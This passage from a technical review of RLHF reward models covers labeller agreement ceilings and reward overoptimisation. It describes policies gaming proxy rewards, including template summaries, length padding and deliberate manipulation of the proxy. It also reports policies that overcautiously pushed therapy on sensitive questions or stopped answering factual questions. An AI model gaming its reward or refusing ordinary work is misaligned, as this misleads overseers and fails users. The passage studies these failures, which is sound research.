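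Labels are no longer independent once labellers discuss them. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on summaries they had discussed, against 65% to 80% otherwise. This higher agreement doesn't raise the accuracy ceiling for labels that people give alone. A model that was also given the labeller's identity could exceed that ceiling by learning that person's tastes.

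The ceiling also changes if the test label is a majority vote. With three voters, an answer preferred by a share q of labellers wins with probability 3q² − 2q³. If every pair splits 84 to 16, the ceiling rises from 84% to 93%, and it approaches 100% as more people vote. A reward model's measured accuracy can therefore rise by up to nine points with three voters, even though the model hasn't changed. If every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, the ceiling stays at 73% for any odd number of voters, since a vote on an evenly split pair is still a coin toss. Before comparing two published accuracies, it is useful to check whether each was measured against single labels or majority votes.

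Some tasks have a correct answer that human labels only approximate. For these tasks, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) derives conditions under which accuracy against combined human votes is a lower bound on accuracy against the correct answers. Many preference comparisons have no correct answer, so a vote can show at most which response more people prefer.

### Measured agreement rates

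In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two labellers agreed on 72% of summary comparisons, so the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 83%. On a subset with more researcher labels, researchers agreed 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. Researchers agreed only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same optimised policy, and about 80% on easier pairs with one machine-written and one human-written summary.

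Comparing single labellers with a vote of three narrows the range. One labeller agreed with a researcher 72% of the time, and a vote of three agreed 77% of the time. If labellers were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair, voting would not have helped. If they split 83 to 17 on every pair, voting would have raised agreement to 78%. If the researcher is treated as a fourth labeller from the same population, the two measured rates imply a ceiling on accuracy of about 80% to 82%. The estimate is sensitive to sampling error, and if the vote's true agreement rate were 75%, the bottom of the range would fall to 76%. Even so, a reward model that only matches a single labeller probably still has several percentage points to gain.

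In more recent datasets, labellers still disagree even when they are experts and take their time. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real work tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations and took over an hour per comparison on average. They agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time.

In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. Language models agreed with people up to 90% of the time, slightly above the formula's maximum of 89% for an 80% agreement rate. With 300 pairs, the standard error is close to 2 points, so chance could explain the excess. The language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but perhaps only because they share biases.

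Agreement is much higher when people check specific facts. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, experts marked work as passing or failing on criteria such as computed values, required fields and formatting rules. They gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time.

| Source | Whose choices | Agreement rate | Possible ceiling for one person's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two labellers, summaries | 72% | 72–83% |
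| *GDPval* | Two occupational experts, finished work | 71% | 71–82% |
| *TaP* | Two annotators, answers to prompts | nearly 80% | about 80–89% |
| Bai and colleagues | A researcher and a crowdworker, dialogue | about 63% | not determined |
| *MKA* | Two experts, objective pass/fail criteria | 99.8% | 99.8–99.9% |

### Careless errors, unclear prompts and differences in taste

Suppose 70% of the labels on a pair favour answer A. This could be because everyone would prefer A after careful reading but each person slips 30% of the time, or because 70% of people always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. In both cases, two random labellers agree 58% of the time, a reward model trained on the pooled labels learns a score gap of 0.85, and the highest accuracy it can reach in predicting individual labels is 70%.

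Asking the same people again can distinguish carelessness from differences in taste. Careless labellers would repeat their own choice only 58% of the time, while people with fixed tastes would always repeat it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models each annotator as having personal scores for the answers, with new random noise in each choice. Extra labels average out the noise but leave the differences between people's scores.

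Labellers also disagree when a prompt is unclear. If someone asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one labeller may expect it to introduce itself in character and another may expect a command prompt. More labels show which reading is more popular, but not what the user meant. Rewriting the prompt or having the model ask the user for clarification could resolve the ambiguity.

People don't always choose the same answer when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, with a standard error of about 5 points on the overall rate, but the result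 suggests that a good deal of disagreement between people comes from choices that the same person wouldn't repeat.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, where a person gave different ratings to exactly the same answer. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The study classifies 25 of 44 such cases as non-attitudes, where the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. Because every case involved inconsistent ratings, they don't show how common inconsistency is. They do show that a person can rate the same answer differently without either rating being a careless mistake.

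In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) studied how much taste people share in graphic design. They had professional designers compare images from four image generators, with five designers judging each pair. Statistical tests ruled out purely random choices on every criterion. Typography and spatial accuracy had roughly twice as much shared signal as colour harmony. They point out that random ratings, a weak shared preference or groups with opposite tastes can all produce similar levels of disagreement, so a single agreement rate isn't enough to identify the cause.

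### Disputed pairs in existing datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined disagreement in two datasets of answers to chatbot prompts. MultiPref has four labels on each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five. The paper counted a pair as disputed if labellers chose different winners, unless everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed.

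They then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
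| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Factual and other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than labelling errors. In one example, labellers disagreed over two answers to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discusses several factors in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. A labeller could prefer either without obviously making a mistake. The share of disagreements due to each cause is less certain, because the three researchers who assigned causes agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.59). Reading a pair also doesn't show whether its labellers would make the same choice again.

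When labellers split evenly, a calibrated reward model should give the two answers nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models separated the answers in disputed pairs about as decisively as those in agreed pairs. One of their models, trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, had an average score gap of 1.57 on agreed pairs, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most labellers called a tie. The gap was larger, at 1.34, on the disputed pairs where labellers strongly preferred opposite answers.

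The researchers also tried using small score gaps to identify disputed pairs. They measured how often a disputed pair ranked as more disputed than an agreed one. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice didn't fix this.

The alternative reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a mean and a variance. A wide range means people are likely to disagree about the answer. This raised the detection score to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Accuracy hardly changed, at 66% and 68%, which fits the derivation of the ceiling. The model should choose the majority's answer whether a pair splits 55 to 45 or 95 to 5, but the reward difference should be smaller for the closer split. Training against a standard reward model pushes the policy strongly toward one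 side of a dispute.

### Estimating a ceiling from a few labels

The simplest way to estimate a ceiling is to average the winning answer's share of the votes on each pair. With few labels per pair, this estimate is too high. If three labellers chose by tossing coins, the winning answer would always get two or three votes, and its average share would be 75%, although nobody could predict a fourth toss with better than 50% accuracy.

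*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured how much estimates of unavoidable error depend on the method used. The main dataset, GoEmotions, contains about 58,000 short texts with an average of 3.4 labels each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a standard classifier had an error rate of 38.8%. Calculating the unavoidable error directly from the vote shares gave 25.8%, which would leave the classifier 13 points to gain. Correcting for the small number of labels per text raised the estimate to 39.1%, so by this estimate the classifier has no room to improve.

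Inoshita also allowed for random labelling noise and used separate groups of labellers to estimate the ceiling and test the classifier. Across the methods, the estimated unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%. A share above 100% is impossible, so it indicates a faulty estimate or mismatched data. After further checks with different settings, Inoshita considered it safe to claim only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable. These labels are emotion categories, so the percentages don't apply to reward models, but comparisons with few labels have the same statistical problem.

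Zhu and colleagues report a ceiling of 74.1% for agreement with a single designer, based on vote shares. They also report 61.1% accuracy for a small model trained on their data. With five voters per pair, random voting would give an average winning share of 69%. If the 74.1% is the average winning share, the ceiling for predicting another designer's vote is between 59% and 69%. The trained model may then be much less than 13 points below the ceiling.

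Assuming that every item is equally hard can also produce a ceiling that is too high. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, converts an agreement rate of 71.7% into a ceiling of about 84% for a task with three possible labels. The calculation assumes that each label is wrong with the same probability on every item. As a check, it predicts that three annotators will all agree on 59.2% of items, close to the observed 59.0%. However, both agreement rates also fit a very different mix, in which 48% of items are unanimous, 39% split evenly between two labels and 13% split evenly among three. The ceiling would then be only 72%.

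Pairwise agreement avoids the bias in vote shares because two labels per pair are enough for an unbiased estimate. However, it gives only a range for the ceiling, and narrowing that range requires more labels per pair. A curve that stops rising is weak evidence of a ceiling by itself, since a judge's stylistic preferences can hide the benefit of a larger model, as they did on some of WorldPM's subjective tests.

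### Does it help to discard disputed labels?

Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter the training data generally made reward models less accurate, even though removing disputed pairs raises a dataset's agreement rate. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. The team usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons. They measured a gain of 1.1 percentage points in accuracy each time the training data doubled. At that rate, spending three labels on three different pairs instead of on the same pair would add about 1.7 points.

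In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) ran a more controlled test on the same summaries. They trained four 13-billion-parameter reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest labeller agreement, one had the lowest, one covered the full range and one was random. The model trained on the full range was the most accurate on a random test set, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement set was by far the least accurate. In one of the most disputed pairs, 22 labellers split 11 to 11, so the label contained almost no information about which summary was better.

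The choice of pairs also affected what the models learned. Gooding and Mansoor compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The model trained on high-agreement pairs did best on factual consistency, at 0.75 against 0.35 for the full-range model. The full-range model did better on coherence, at 0.54 against 0.35, and on relevance, at 0.74 against 0.51. Training on pairs with an obvious winner may help a model detect clear faults but not subtler aspects of quality. The experiment covered one task and small datasets, so it doesn't show that the same mix would be best at larger scale.

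Several later datasets filter heavily anyway. *HelpSteer2* (2024) excluded about half of all annotations, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. This version of kappa measures agreement between labellers and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) kept the three most similar annotations on each pair and removed pairs where even those differed widely, which brought kappa to 0.843. Removing ties as well raised it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for its 40,476 comparisons.

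These figures cover only the labels kept after selection, so they are a poor guide to how often people agree. Any five choices between two answers include at least three that match, so keeping the three most similar would produce perfect agreement even if people chose by tossing a coin. When Zhang and colleagues restored the excluded HelpSteer2 annotations, kappa for preferences was 0.389. A reward model can reach high accuracy on a test set filtered this way, but that doesn't show how well it predicts people's choices on the removed pairs.

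Developers can also keep weak preferences and give them less influence. Some earlier methods turn the strength of a preference into a probability, such as 95% for "significantly better" and 65% for "negligibly better". The loss is lowest at a score gap of 2.9 for the strong preference and 0.6 for the weak one. Other methods require a larger gap for strong preferences or multiply the loss on those preferences by a fixed weight. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticise these methods because developers have to choose the numbers by hand. Their method divides the range of score gaps into intervals, one for each level of preference, and learns the boundaries from the data along with the scores. It matched or beat the earlier methods on tests of chat, reasoning and safety, and it predicted the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the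 time.

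## What happens to true quality as a policy is optimised harder?

As a policy is optimised against a fixed reward model, people like its answers more at first and then less, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't show when people will start to like the answers less. Researchers find that point by training several policies, each further from the reference policy than the last, and judging their answers independently.

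### Curves judged by people

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts against an early version of their reward model, using a range of KL penalties. The reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of those comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and that policy's KL divergence from its starting point was just 1.8 nats. The most heavily optimised of the new policies reached about 250 nats.

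Labellers compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters, and the researchers compared the results with the win rates that the reward model predicted. Under light optimisation, labellers preferred the policy's summaries more often, as predicted. With more optimisation, their preference fell short of the prediction and then declined. Under the heaviest optimisation, higher reward model scores went with summaries that labellers liked less.

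The summaries from the 250-nat policy are plainly bad. One poster's own summary gives his age and city and says he would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Stiennon and colleagues published eight such summaries, and all eight contain the words "despite" and "negatively effecting", whether the post is about a broken fridge, old scars or a roommate's rent. The policy had learned a template that scored well and applied it to every post. The summaries still convey the rough gist, so the reward model's scores still depended partly on content.

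Overoptimisation is hard to detect from a reward model's accuracy alone. The final 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with a labeller on 69.7% of pairs written by a policy before reinforcement learning, and on 62.3% of pairs written by a mildly optimised policy 14 nats away. Agreement between labellers also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, so the optimised summaries were probably harder for anyone to rank. A drop in accuracy on optimised answers is therefore weak evidence against a reward model unless someone measures how often people agree on the same pairs.

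Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 summaries per post, and compared their reward models with ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Preference for the summaries ROUGE selected peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than preference for those the reward models selected. Overoptimisation therefore also happens with measures that aren't learned. With a better proxy, quality peaks later and at a higher level.

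*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a simulator for testing training methods without paying for human labels, contains a second curve based on human preferences. As the policies' proxy reward increased, their win rate in comparisons rose and then fell. The win rate did not fall when GPT-4, given a simple prompt, supplied the preferences instead, so a developer relying on that simulation would have concluded that the policy could safely train for much longer. Adding random errors to the simulated labels reproduced the fall, which was strongest when the labels also came from 13 different simulated annotators.

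### Scoring the policy with a second reward model

To track a policy without collecting human judgements at every stage of training, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They optimised the policy against one, the train model, and scored its answers with the other, the test model. Both scores should rise if the policy is really improving, but only the train model's score should rise if the policy is exploiting quirks that model picked up from its half of the data.

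The two scores stayed close for roughly the first 150,000 training samples and then separated, with the test model giving the lower score. The researchers repeated this with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and the scores eventually diverged in every case. Answers in these runs were limited to 32 tokens, about a sentence or two, so the 150,000 figure may not apply to policies that write longer answers.

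This test can miss much of the overoptimisation, because both reward models had the same design and learned from the same crowdworkers, so they probably shared many errors. If both overvalue confident answers with subtle mistakes, a policy that writes more of them will gain on both scores, and the gap between the scores will stay small. Bai and colleagues acknowledge this problem. So although a gap shows that overoptimisation has begun, the policy may have stopped improving even when there isn't one.

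They also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of their final policy from different points in training. The policy improved considerably, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. A large part of the discrepancy came from a difference in the conversations being judged, rather than from the policy exploiting the reward model. During training, the reward model scored single replies at the end of conversations that other models had written. The crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policy, and the reward model's average scores on those conversations were much closer to the crowdworkers' judgements. The remaining gap could come from real errors in the reward model, or from the assumption that score differences add up. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, A does not necessarily beat C as often as a 4-point gap implies.

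A single policy can also be past the peak on one kind of prompt and short of it on another, which an average over all prompts would hide. At an earlier stage of the project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies responded to any remotely sensitive question by urging the user to seek therapy or professional help. The policies' scores on harmful requests were already near the top of the range in the training data, while those on ordinary requests had room to rise. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too far for harmlessness and not far enough for helpfulness.

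### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people, which let them measure the curves precisely enough to fit equations to them. In the main experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned to imitate human-written answers to a broad mix of instructions. The researchers optimised it against each of their proxy reward models, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

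The gold model's labels never conflict. Gao and colleagues tried sampling them in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier. Even with these consistent labels, gold reward fell under heavy optimisation, so label noise can't be the only cause of overoptimisation. *AlpacaFarm* found no fall without label noise, possibly because cleaner labels move the peak beyond the range its runs covered.

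The researchers set the reference policy's average score to zero and rescaled gold scores to a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above that average. As the distance d increased, the gold reward R followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and across reward models, and they change fairly smoothly as the reward model grows. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it later fit results up to n = 60,000.

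The formulas are easier to read if both sides are divided by d, so that the left side becomes the average gain per unit of distance. For best-of-n, this average starts at α and drops by β with every further unit. For reinforcement learning, it equals α when the policy has moved one unit, which is one nat, and drops by 0.69β each time the distance doubles. So α measures how much early optimisation improves true quality, and β measures how quickly the average gain shrinks. If β were zero, gold reward would keep rising linearly with distance. Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to different kinds of error in the proxy.

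The second formula can't be right for very small distances. Its slope at distance d is α − β − β log d, which grows without limit as d approaches zero because log d becomes ever more negative. The first tiny change to the policy would then bring an infinite improvement per unit of distance. Gao and colleagues knew this and tried two alternatives. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a sensible initial slope of α, but predicted the later part of the curve much worse. A power law, d(α − βdᵞ), also starts with slope α but needs a third coefficient. The best fits had small values of γ, for which dᵞ is close to 1 + γ log d, making the power law nearly the same as the original formula. They kept the simpler original, which works at the distances developers need, though not when the policy has barely moved.

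The proxy reward was harder to describe. It rises roughly in proportion to d, as Bai and colleagues had also found, but neither a straight line nor the formulas above predicted it well at large distances. This is awkward for developers because they can see only the proxy reward during a real training run.

Both formulas describe averages over many prompts. Gao and colleagues also show best-of-n at work on a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a small proxy of 12 million parameters:

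| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward never falls as the sample grows, because a larger sample still contains the earlier best answer. The gold reward rises and falls. The gold model also scores the pothole above the sponge, the answer to the riddle, and a person might well disagree with that ranking.

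The researchers saw similar-looking curves when they repeated the experiment on the question-answering task from WebGPT.

### Where gold reward peaks

The peak is the point where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

d* = α / 2β

Putting this distance back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R* = α² / 4β

Gold reward peaks at a distance of α/2β, although a caption in the appendix to Gao and colleagues' paper gives this expression as the maximum gold score. The curve is a symmetrical arch, so gold reward returns to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the peak divergence. Beyond that, the policy is worse than it was before optimisation.

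For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and therefore

d* = e^(α/β − 1)

R* = βd*

Gold reward returns to zero at a distance of e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times the distance at the peak. The divergence there is 7.4 times its value at the peak. Relative to the position of the peak, gold reward falls more gently than it does for best-of-n.

Suppose, for illustration, that best-of-n has α = 0.6 and β = 0.12. True quality peaks when the square root of the divergence is 0.6/0.24 = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats, and the height of the peak is 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. For large n, the divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so the peak is at an n of about e^(6.25 + 1), or 1,400. Drawing more answers than that per prompt would waste computation and make the chosen answers slightly worse.

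If reinforcement learning has α = 0.4 and β = 0.15, then α/β is 2.67, the peak distance is e^1.67 = 5.3, and the peak divergence is 28 nats. The peak's height is 0.15 × 5.3 = 0.79.

| KL divergence (nats) | n that gives this divergence | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
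| 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 0.79 |
| 100 | out of reach | – | 0.55 |
| 207 | out of reach | – | 0 |

With these numbers, 16 samples give almost four fifths of the largest gain available from best-of-n. Best-of-n also avoids the worst of the fall in true quality in practice, because nobody will draw 200 billion answers to one question. But a reinforcement learning run can reach 100 or 200 nats simply by continuing, as Stiennon and colleagues' 250-nat policy did.

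The peak's location depends strongly on the coefficients, particularly for reinforcement learning, where it varies exponentially with α/β. If β were 10% higher in the example, the optimal budget for reinforcement learning would drop from 28 nats to 17, and the optimal n for best-of-n would drop from 1,400 to about 475. However, each curve is flat near its peak. A developer who stopped reinforcement learning at 17 nats when the true peak was at 28 would get a gold reward of 0.77 instead of 0.79. A rough estimate of the optimal budget is therefore good enough for many purposes, but overshooting it several times over is a serious mistake.

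### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain in gold reward, and that its gold reward starts to fall at a larger divergence. The invented coefficients above reproduce this pattern. Best-of-n reaches a gold reward of 0.75 at 6.25 nats, while reinforcement learning needs about 13 nats.

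Best-of-n only chooses among answers sampled from the reference policy, so its divergence from that policy grows slowly. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at each step, building on the changes from previous steps. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Some of that movement doesn't affect quality. A policy that switched from American to British spelling would move away from the reference policy without its answers getting better or worse. A small, well-aimed change can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation within one method but a bad one for comparing methods. A developer who finds the best amount of divergence with cheap best-of-n experiments can't use the same number of nats for reinforcement learning. Doing so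 in the example would mean stopping at a gold reward of 0.66 and missing a sixth of the possible gain.

Proxy reward works better than divergence for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the curves for the two methods looked much more alike, though not identical. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward to achieve the same gold reward as best-of-n, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak.

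Stiennon and colleagues had noticed the same thing with human judges. When a policy trained by reinforcement learning and a best-of-n policy had the same average proxy reward, labellers rated their summaries about equally good, although the reinforcement learning policy was further from the reference policy. Because this result comes from people, the similarity is less likely to be an artefact of the gold model.

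### A plateau instead of a fall

Many developers use a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested it in separate runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given divergence, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward but no better gold reward. It only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so its effect on gold reward was the same as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

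If a penalty works like early stopping, a suitable one should make gold reward level off near its peak instead of falling. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports such a plateau in open Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained with a KL penalty of 0.005. Gold reward was the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. In one run, it peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while proxy reward kept rising. Across all the main runs, the final gold reward was at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Gold reward fell further in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty than in runs with stronger ones, which supports the researchers' view that the penalty produced the plateau.

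The gap between proxy and gold reward can keep growing while gold reward stays flat. Wang and colleagues put both rewards on the same scale and measured how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. In that run, the unmatched share was 7% at step 50 and 39% at step 600. At the end of training, it ranged from 41% to 66% across the four combinations of policy and proxy. A developer who relied on the proxy reward would have overestimated the improvement by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9.

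The policies also changed in ways that average gold reward didn't capture. Wang and colleagues asked them factual questions, along with questions about studies, towns and companies that don't exist, and had another language model classify the responses:

| Policy | Proxy it trained against | Correct answers to factual questions | No answer to factual questions | Invented details about things that don't exist |
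|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details almost every time. Those trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering and explained how to look the answer up, and one of them answered only 2% of the questions correctly. Both proxies had 79.8% accuracy on held-out comparisons, so accuracy did not predict which behaviour a policy would learn. The prompts used to measure gold reward rarely included such questions, so the average could stay level while policies became much worse at answering them.

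## Why does quality rise with the square root of the divergence and then fall?

Quality rises with the distance d because small changes to a policy produce very little divergence, and because a given divergence limits how much the reward can increase. Errors in the reward model cause the fall, but not all kinds of error do. In the theory, "true reward" means whatever the developer wants to increase, and experiments use the gold reward in its place.

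### Why small changes pay

Bai and colleagues explained the straight line between reward and d by considering a very small change to the policy. The divergence is zero if the policy stays the same and positive if it changes in any direction, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change. Some small changes raise reward in direct proportion to their size, because nobody has optimised the reference policy for reward. Reward therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

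In the earlier example with three answers scoring 0, 1 and 2, moving 0.30 of the probability from the worst answer to the best raises the average score by 0.6 and produces a divergence of 0.275 nats. Moving half as much raises the average by 0.3 and produces a divergence of only 0.071 nats, so doubling the gain requires nearly four times the divergence.

Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy changed only slightly during most of their training. This can't be true of whole answers, since a policy 25 nats from its reference gives very different probabilities to complete texts. But over a 200-token answer, 25 nats averages only 0.125 nats per token, so the probabilities for each token may have changed only slightly. Bai and colleagues also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on reward at a given divergence.

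### A limit on what divergence can buy

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves such a limit, assuming that the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ and that the reference policy chooses among answers without regard to their reward. A policy with divergence K from the reference policy can then gain at most σ√(2K) in true reward over it, however it was trained.

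Let Q be the joint distribution of the rewards and the chosen answer under the reference policy, and P the corresponding distribution under the new policy. P and Q differ only in how the answer is chosen, so the divergence of P from Q is K. Let R be the reward of the chosen answer.

1. The entropy inequality holds for any function f: E_P[f] ≤ K + log E_Q[e^f]. To see why, multiply Q by e^f and divide by Z = E_Q[e^f], so that the probabilities again add up to one. The divergence of P from this new distribution is K − E_P[f] + log Z. No divergence is negative, and rearranging gives the inequality.
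2. Choose f = t(R − μ), where t is any positive number. The left side becomes t times the gain Δ, so tΔ ≤ K + log E_Q[e^(t(R − μ))].
3. Under the reference policy R is Gaussian, and the expectation on the right equals e^(t²σ²/2). Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This is true for every t, so the best bound comes from the t that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Both terms then equal σ√(K/2), and their sum is σ√(2K).

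A policy 2 nats away can gain at most 2 standard deviations, and a policy 8 nats away at most 4. Best-of-n comes close to this limit if it selects on the true reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the classical result that the highest of n Gaussian draws averages just under √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. For n = 16 the average is 1.77, compared with a limit of 1.92 at the same divergence, and for n = 1,000 it is 3.24, compared with 3.44.

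The same proof limits the proxy reward, where σ is the spread of the proxy's scores. If those scores are roughly Gaussian, Bai and colleagues guessed correctly about an upper limit. But the limit never decreases as the divergence grows, so it can't explain the fall in quality.

### Noise that slows the rise without reversing it

Gao and colleagues discuss the fall in terms of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They use a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant, in which the mildest form is regressional Goodhart. Here the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z. A high score is then partly merit and partly luck. If both are Gaussian, an answer whose proxy score is s points above average has an expected true reward above average by

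s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The gain splits in proportion to the variances. If they are equal, half of every gain in proxy reward is real.

Suppose X and Z each have a standard deviation of 1, so the proxy's is √2. With 8 nats of divergence, the best policy against the proxy gains 5.7 points of proxy reward and 2.8 of true reward. A perfect proxy would gain 4 points of true reward, so the noise removes 29% of the possible gain. That percentage is the same at any divergence, and true reward never falls as divergence grows. This proxy would pick the better of two ordinary answers 75% of the time, which is within the range of real reward models.

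Causal Goodhart works in much the same way. Long answers may tend to be good because well-informed writers have more to say, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. A policy that optimises for length gains proxy reward but no true reward.

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficient α in their fitted curves as a measure of these milder effects. It is lower than the slope of the proxy reward, and the difference is the share of the gain that is due to luck. The measured gold reward eventually falls, so either the noise violates the formula's assumptions or some other effect is at work.

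### Errors on unfamiliar answers

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is reliable on answers like those in its training data but unreliable on answers unlike them. Gao and colleagues again use length as their example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra words stop helping. They expected this effect to account for most of the fall in quality and most of the coefficient β.

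A small calculation shows how complete the failure can be. Let x be an answer's length in standard deviations from the average, with a Gaussian distribution, and let the true reward be x − 0.1x². Longer is better up to x = 5, and fewer than one ordinary answer in a million is longer than that. A proxy that always prefers the longer answer therefore gets practically every ordinary comparison right. Optimising against it raises the average length by √2 · d and changes the true reward by

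1.41d − 0.2d²

This has the same form as the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. The true reward peaks at 12.5 nats, returns to its starting level at 50 nats, and keeps falling, even though the proxy is almost 100% accurate on held-out comparisons.

Bai and colleagues likewise blamed a shortage of data for their reward models' poor reliability at high scores. Gao and colleagues found that β shrinks smoothly as the reward model grows, and took this to mean that larger models are more robust on unfamiliar answers.

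The classification has a fourth form, adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted laws might no longer hold once models could.

### Errors with heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy's scores have a heavy tail under the reference policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily little divergence. If the true reward has a light tail, such a small divergence can't change it much, so these policies are hardly better than the reference policy. A KL penalty doesn't rule them out, because their small divergence incurs little penalty.

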